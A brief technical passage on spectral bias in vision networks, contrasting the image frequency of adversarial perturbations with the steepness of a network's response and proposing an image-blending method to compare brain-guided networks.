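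Spectral bias concerns response frequency during training, but Shao and colleagues measured the image frequencies of perturbations for trained networks. That measurement would not distinguish sin(0.5·m(x)) from sin(20·m(x)), where m(x) is the mean brightness. The best attack on either function brightens or darkens the whole picture, which is the lowest possible image frequency, but the second function responds up to 40 times as steeply. Researchers could compare response frequencies in the brain-guided networks by using Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' method of blending whole images into one another.
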